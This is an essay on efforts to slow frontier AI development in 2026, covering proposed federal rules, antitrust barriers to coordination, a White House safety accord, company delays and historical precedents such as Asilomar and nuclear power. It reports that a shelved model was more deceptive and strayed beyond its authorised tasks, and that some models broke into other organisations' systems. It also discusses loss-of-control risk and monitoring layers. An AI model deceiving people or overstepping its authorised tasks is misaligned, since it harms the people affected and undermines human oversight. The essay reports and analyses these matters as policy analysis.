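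At the end of November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes much of the detail:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test and audit frontier models. The government could block a release, or even training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
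- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could make the wait substantially longer.
- The law would also pace the frontier more generally. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

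Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes him replying to people who think liability is enough that AI needs regulation "in addition to" existing product liability rules. These proposals would restrict developers far more than the state laws passed so far. They may also find more support in the new Congress. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports growing calls for restrictions as the balance of power shifts in Washington.

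### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law is based on the premise that competition benefits the public. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal almost automatically. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as a better product. A company that loses a private antitrust case generally pays three times the damage it caused, and the government can prosecute the worst cases as crimes.

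If developers agreed to improve their models more slowly, a court might see this as a limit on output, and good intentions might not be a defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering could be dangerous, but the Court said companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because only Congress can make that exception.

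The government has also sued companies for slowing technology down. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. Pollution controls protect the public, whereas the AI that developers would hold back might endanger it, but judges could find it hard to give that difference much weight after the 1978 ruling.

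The first lawsuit came about a week after Amodei's essay. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. The plaintiffs claim this could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

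The consumers built their case from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. ABC News reports that Altman was talking about addressing AI safety, which a company can do by itself. His remark therefore doesn't necessarily suggest a plan to coordinate illegally, though it can look that way next to Amodei's.

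The consumers will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Petrol stations on the same road often copy each other's prices, which is legal as long as each one decides for itself. Four leaders who publicly support a slower pace haven't necessarily agreed on anything more, especially when none has said what "slower" means.

The companies can already cooperate on safety in several ways. The table shows how American law would likely treat each arrangement, though the details would matter.

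| What companies might do | Legal position without an exemption |
|---|---|
| Slow down by their own separate decisions | Lawful, even if they copy one another |
| Ask Congress together for a speed limit | Lawful |
| Share safety research and warnings about attacks | Usually lawful if they leave out prices, customers and release plans |
| Write common safety tests | Usually lawful if the process is fair and the tests have a sound technical basis |
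| Use the same outside evaluators | Usually lawful if the evaluators don't pass on business plans |
| Agree on how fast to improve models or when to release them | Very risky |

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. They are right that companies don't need a broad exemption for most safety work. But agreeing on a common speed is the only step in the table that companies probably can't take, and it is also the only one that would relieve them of the fear that their rivals will speed up.

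Companies can seek permission in other ways. The Justice Department can tell them that it doesn't plan to sue over a particular agreement, but customers can still sue. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor some voluntary agreements between competitors, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used the act in 2020 to help companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It is unclear whether an agreement to slow AI would qualify.

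If a law set the same limit on the pace of development for everyone, companies would not need an exemption for this purpose, because they could obey the law without making a deal with one another. Such a law would also address the complaint that companies want to write the rules in private.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump brought several of the rivals together at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the people who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord's name uses "super intelligence" because Trump had adopted it as his new term for AI in general. He ordered federal agencies to use the term the same day.

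The companies agreed that anyone training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both during training and in use. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and includes making sure that models don't break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
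3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Banks manage risk in a similar way, and this approach could catch real failures. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report, published the same day, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started to break into other organisations' systems. Such warnings would be harder to ignore if they went directly to an independent board committee.

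None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. A developer could double its pace and still comply, as long as its controls worked. Basu summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". The controls might still slow development indirectly, for example if an auditor found a problem that took months to fix, but the Accord does not require a company to wait for the fix.

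The Accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signers left open turning it into law later. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Sacks seemed more satisfied and wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

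The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which they can probably do without an antitrust exemption. The government then created a group of its own. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of it on 4 October, and that its members include Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

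### What the companies changed

Altman said OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Staying private spared OpenAI from having to win over public investors, but the company was still pursuing growth. Basu reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

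The second change was to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited perhaps a few weeks longer for a new model than the company had planned. Still, shelving a model that was nearly ready to sell is better evidence of willingness to slow down than a post agreeing with Amodei.

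Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But evaluators will be much less useful if employees are afraid to speak openly with them, and some may be afraid after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic first wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights. No actual or suspected security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow it down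 for longer than six weeks.

The last change was a short version of the waiting period that Amodei wanted in federal law. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making later models more capable, so capability researchers have to keep using older models. Anthropic describes this as an experiment.

### Is a 14-day wait worth anything?

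Häggström thinks these measures are hopelessly small and that the only safe option is to stop AI development. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been more accurate.

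He assumes it will take six more generations of Claude to reach an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop. If each generation causes a 14-day wait and nothing advances in the meantime, the total delay is 84 days (6 × 14), or less than three months. A wait of 60 to 90 days per generation would add up to 360 to 540 days, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for.

The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers can continue to work with the previous model. In a simple version,

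days lost per generation = length of wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed),

where each speed is how fast research goes with that model. If the old model lets researchers work at half the speed of the new one, a 14-day wait costs them 7 days. Over six generations, they lose 42 days. If the old model gives them 80% of the new speed, they lose only about 17.

Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, used a much more detailed model to estimate the effect of the waiting periods. The table gives the median delays before AI could do two kinds of work.

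| Waiting period | All AI research | Nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain, and the figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that it applies to every small improvement in a model. A real company could decide that most small improvements don't "advance the frontier" and skip the wait. Even under the generous assumption, the longer wait adds well under a year.

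Lifland estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods to use once training begins. Anthropic could still lose customers if its next product arrives later, so Amodei can be right that the delay is expensive even if it barely postpones the danger.

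Lifland nevertheless welcomes the 14-day wait, partly because it lets a company practise using one. For instance, Anthropic could find out whether its staff can separate capability research from safety research, and whether evaluators can tell which model someone used. Once that works, extending the wait from 14 days to 60 takes little extra work. A rival could also copy a short wait without giving up much, so developers could use one to test each other before risking more.

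But a small step can also make people think they have done enough. Sacks's reaction to the Accord shows how quickly that can happen. Lifland doesn't think small steps are enough. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible while it seeks a deal with China.

Häggström's other objection is moral. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, but he hasn't promised that Anthropic will wait that long by itself. Häggström argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever other companies do. Amodei replies that a halt would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay its benefits, and that careful developers can make powerful AI safe. If they can't, the other two points are much weaker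 reasons to continue.

### What kept the steps so small?

Antitrust law can explain why the companies didn't agree on a common speed limit, but not why their individual delays were so short. Anthropic could have waited 90 days instead of 14 without anyone's permission, and OpenAI could have adopted its own waiting period.

Competition better explains the short wait. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days under a law covering every frontier developer and 14 days for Anthropic alone, a difference of 46 to 76 days per model. Anthropic may have chosen the shorter wait partly because it wanted to start with a small experiment. But if it would accept the longer wait when its competitors had to wait too, competition is shortening this precaution by weeks for each new model.

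The September replies suggest that the other leading developers might accept a common limit. But a company could publicly support pacing in general while opposing any limit strict enough to affect it. A company would give much better evidence of its intentions by publishing the exact rule it would accept if its rivals accepted it too.

The government could have made it easier to find out whether the companies would accept a slower pace. Trump got six of them, including several bitter rivals, to sign the Accord in less than three weeks, so getting them to talk wasn't the main problem. He could have asked them to support a law with a common waiting period, but he wanted American companies to keep moving quickly, and the Accord reflects that. The companies might have refused anything stricter. Limiting the pace of development in the Accord could also have caused legal trouble, because a president's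 encouragement doesn't by itself exempt an agreement from antitrust law.

The companies did accept some delays on their own, but so far only ones they could withstand. Amodei says Anthropic will delay pretraining beyond January if necessary. That decision may be harder if the security work isn't finished by then and a rival is about to release a stronger model, because Anthropic will have to decide how much further it is willing to fall behind.

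## Where has dangerous research been slowed, and what was different?

Scientists, governments and voters have slowed valuable work before, sometimes for decades, so the value of AI doesn't by itself explain why the delays that AI companies accepted in 2026 lasted only weeks. In the earlier cases, the people who wanted to go ahead usually needed someone else's money or permission, and few of them expected to get rich soon. AI developers already earn billions, and no American law requires them to get permission before training a model.

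### The case that restraint is ordinary

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year.

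Grace also doubts that economic forces are as strong as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

Restraint doesn't always need a treaty. Grace points out that quite different countries ended up with similar rules on genetically modifying people, without agreeing on them first. A developer may not have a good reason to race even if a rival is racing. In one of Grace's models, a developer faces a rival that puts no effort into safety. If the developer puts all its effort into safety, its chance of finishing first falls from 50% to zero. In the model it should still do so, because half the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival. This result depends on the rival using the research, and Grace says these models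 probably aren't very good.

A list like Grace's can also include technologies that people dropped because they weren't worth the money. Grace allows that this may be true of chemical weapons. It therefore matters what stopped the work in each case.

### Gene splicing, 1974–75

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In 1971, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague warned that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene, and the laboratory dropped the experiment. Other scientists soon put different genes into *E. coli*.

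In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

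The scientists who called for a halt to some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 had no power to enforce it. Many of their colleagues protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The halt lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that the work could resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in 1976. The most dangerous experiments required airlocks and showers on exit, and some required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress never made these rules law, but the NIH funded most of the research and could withdraw its money.

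Fear of harm clearly caused this halt, since the experiments were cheap and scientists were keen to do them. Some also feared that public debate "would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", as Berg put it in a remark quoted in *Trust in Science*, which compares Asilomar with later debates about gene editing. Berg later concluded that the experiments had been safe all along. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), he writes that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of them without any documented harm to public health.

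Commercial interest in gene cloning was already growing. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the halt. The biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976, and several teams raced to produce insulin. In 1977, one of them, at the University of California, San Francisco, found that it had broken the NIH rules by using a piece of carrier DNA before the agency had finished approving it, and destroyed the bacteria. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work again where scientists had strong financial interests.

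### Virus research, 2014–17

In October 2014, the US government paused funding for research that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Three years earlier, two teams had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Then, in the summer of 2014, a mistake at a federal laboratory may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax.

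The pause affected 21 projects, though the NIH later let 10 of them continue. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such research. The government imposed the pause because it feared an accident, and could enforce it because it controlled the funding. It could only ask privately funded researchers to stop, and it had no authority over laboratories abroad that didn't take its money.

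Nobody openly defied the pause, but people still argue about whether some work evaded it. In 2016, the NIH decided that the pause didn't apply to coronavirus experiments it was helping to fund in Wuhan, China. Critics think it should have applied. A rule against AI "capabilities" research would lead to similar arguments about what it covered.

### Edited babies

Restraint on editing human embryos for pregnancy has lasted longer. CRISPR, a cheap and precise gene-editing tool, made such editing practical in the 2010s. In 2015, prominent scientists, including some who had led the 1974 call for a halt, urged colleagues not to use it to make babies. Many countries already banned the practice, and by 2020 more than 70 did. Since 2015, the US Congress has prevented regulators from considering applications to do it. Laboratory research on embryos that nobody will implant has continued in several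 countries.

The one famous defector was the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in November 2018 the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. By the end of 2025, no other team had announced an edited baby.

Ethical objections and fear of harming the children were the main reasons embryo editing slowed, but there was also little money to lose by holding back. Fertility clinics can already screen embryos for many inherited diseases, and parents who wanted a cleverer or stronger child would have to wait years to find out whether the editing had worked. But a start-up raised about $30 million in 2025 to research embryo editing, so the restraint may become harder to maintain.

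### Nuclear power

Nuclear power was worth much more. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that blocking or discouraging new plants has sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year. It also attributes a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety regulation. At first, each doubling of capacity made plants cheaper by a steady percentage. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants, so they had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

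But in the United States, cost probably mattered more than fear. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, but every reactor they ordered in the following five years was later cancelled. That decline began well before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made plants expensive to finance. Fear contributed by making the rules stricter, but many utilities would have had good reasons to cancel anyway.

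Italy is a better example of fear stopping a technology. Its voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and it had shut its last reactors by 1990. France kept its reactors running, and China now builds more than any other country. No agreement required either country to stop. Italy could stop alone without running short of power because it could buy electricity from its neighbours.

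### How AI compares

| Case | Who did the work | Money at stake then | Visible harm | Ease of checking | Professional norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | A small research field | Little so far | None | Fairly easy, through a shared funder | Disputed, but everyone complied |
| Virus research | 21 affected projects | Little | Laboratory accidents | Easy for publicly funded work | Divided |
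| Edited babies | Potentially many clinics | Modest | Few cases | Hard before a birth | Very strong |
| Nuclear plants | Dozens of utilities | Large, but widely shared | Famous accidents | Very easy | Strong on obeying safety rules |
| Frontier AI | A few leaders, others months behind | Very large | Break-ins, no mass disaster | Hard inside a data centre | Divided |

The biggest difference between AI and the technologies that were slowed is probably who gets the money. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which no utility can charge for. AI Impacts considers this sort of uncertainty about who would profit the main reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation. There is much less uncertainty about who would profit from AI, because developers already sell it to customers. The number of developers isn't what makes AI unusual, since only a few companies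 are at the frontier.

AI also pays off sooner than nuclear power, since a nuclear plant can take a decade to build. A commenter on the essay *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. A politician who slows AI therefore takes away gains that voters and investors expect soon.

For many of the slower technologies, companies also needed a regulator's approval. AI Impacts notes that people blame regulators who approve something harmful but rarely credit them for approving something useful. Regulators therefore tend to refuse when in doubt. American law requires no such approval for AI, so a developer in doubt can go ahead. Amodei's proposed federal law would change this.

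Limits on AI development are also harder to check than limits on nuclear reactors. A reactor under construction is easy to see, but a data centre training a powerful model can look much like one updating a search engine. Secret work has undermined limits on dangerous research before. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty that took effect in March 1975.

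A single violation could also matter more with AI. A country that builds half as many nuclear plants avoids about half of the waste. But if one AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a rule that stopped nine out of ten developers might not prevent it. This is a good reason to doubt that restraint alone would be enough, though restraint could still delay the danger. Grace criticises the habit of treating a delay as worthless because it can't last forever.

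### The dispute over code-breaking

In late 2026, the US government reportedly tried to stop one kind of AI research. Encryption relies on mathematical problems too hard for an attacker to solve, and AI had become very good at mathematics. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two new attacks. One weakened a proposed method of signing digital documents, and the other worked on a simplified version of a common cipher. Neither threatened any system in use.

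Anthropic and OpenAI later found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and told the government privately. On 3 December, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked both companies to halt this research. The NSA wanted them to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether all the companies agreed. On 8 December, the NSA disputed these reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

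On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement that announced no pause and didn't mention a request for one. But the companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The geneticists of 1974 had done nearly the opposite, stopping the experiments and then debating the danger in front of 16 journalists. That was sensible when the danger came from making a new organism, but a weakness in encryption already exists and becomes dangerous when people learn how to use it.

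The companies argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that researchers should be careful about what they disclose but shouldn't slow discovery, because nobody can assume that mathematical results will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

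This argument depends on how soon a rival would find the same weakness. Suppose defenders need six months to replace a weak code after a warning. If a rival would find the weakness in eight months, doing the research now gives defenders enough time. If the rival would need ten years, defenders might have replaced the code by then anyway, and the research mostly creates a secret that someone could steal. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal it.

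The argument is also weaker once researchers have found the flaw, because defenders can start work without seeing a complete attack. VandeHei writes that the companies hadn't broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. A pause at that point could delay a working attack and still leave defenders with the warning. The NSA had already told organisations on 2 December to move faster to newer codes, and Anthropic and OpenAI planned to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

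### Is it easier to restrict one danger?

The cryptography dispute suggests that governments find narrow restraint easier to support than a general slowdown. Trump rejected a general slowdown in September, but his administration reportedly asked for a pause in this field soon afterwards. The threat was also easy to understand. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged that week and that a US official felt the need to say that nobody was draining bank accounts.

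VandeHei makes the larger claim that the administration has secretly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. The article doesn't name the models or give details, so outsiders can't judge how often this happened or how long the delays were. If the claim is true, developers sometimes need the government's permission even though no public law requires it.

Researchers and companies also lose less when restraint is narrow. The geneticists gave up two types of experiment and carried on with the rest of their research. Similarly, an AI company can block questions about biological weapons and still sell its model to almost everyone.

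It is harder to restrict what a general-purpose model can do. A biologist can decide not to put a tumour gene into a bacterium, but an AI developer can't easily make a model much better at mathematics without also making it better at breaking codes. The developer may also discover a dangerous ability only after training. Moonshot tried to reduce its model's hacking skills and only partly succeeded. Each new generation of models could therefore need a longer list of restrictions.

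Loss of control is even harder to restrict in this way, because almost any sufficiently capable agent could cause it. The closest thing to a dangerous experiment is probably using a new model to build a stronger one. Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts this use, and Amodei's proposed law would restrict it for longer. But developers expect much of their future progress to come from using AI this way, so a strict limit could hold back their progress almost as much as a general slowdown would.
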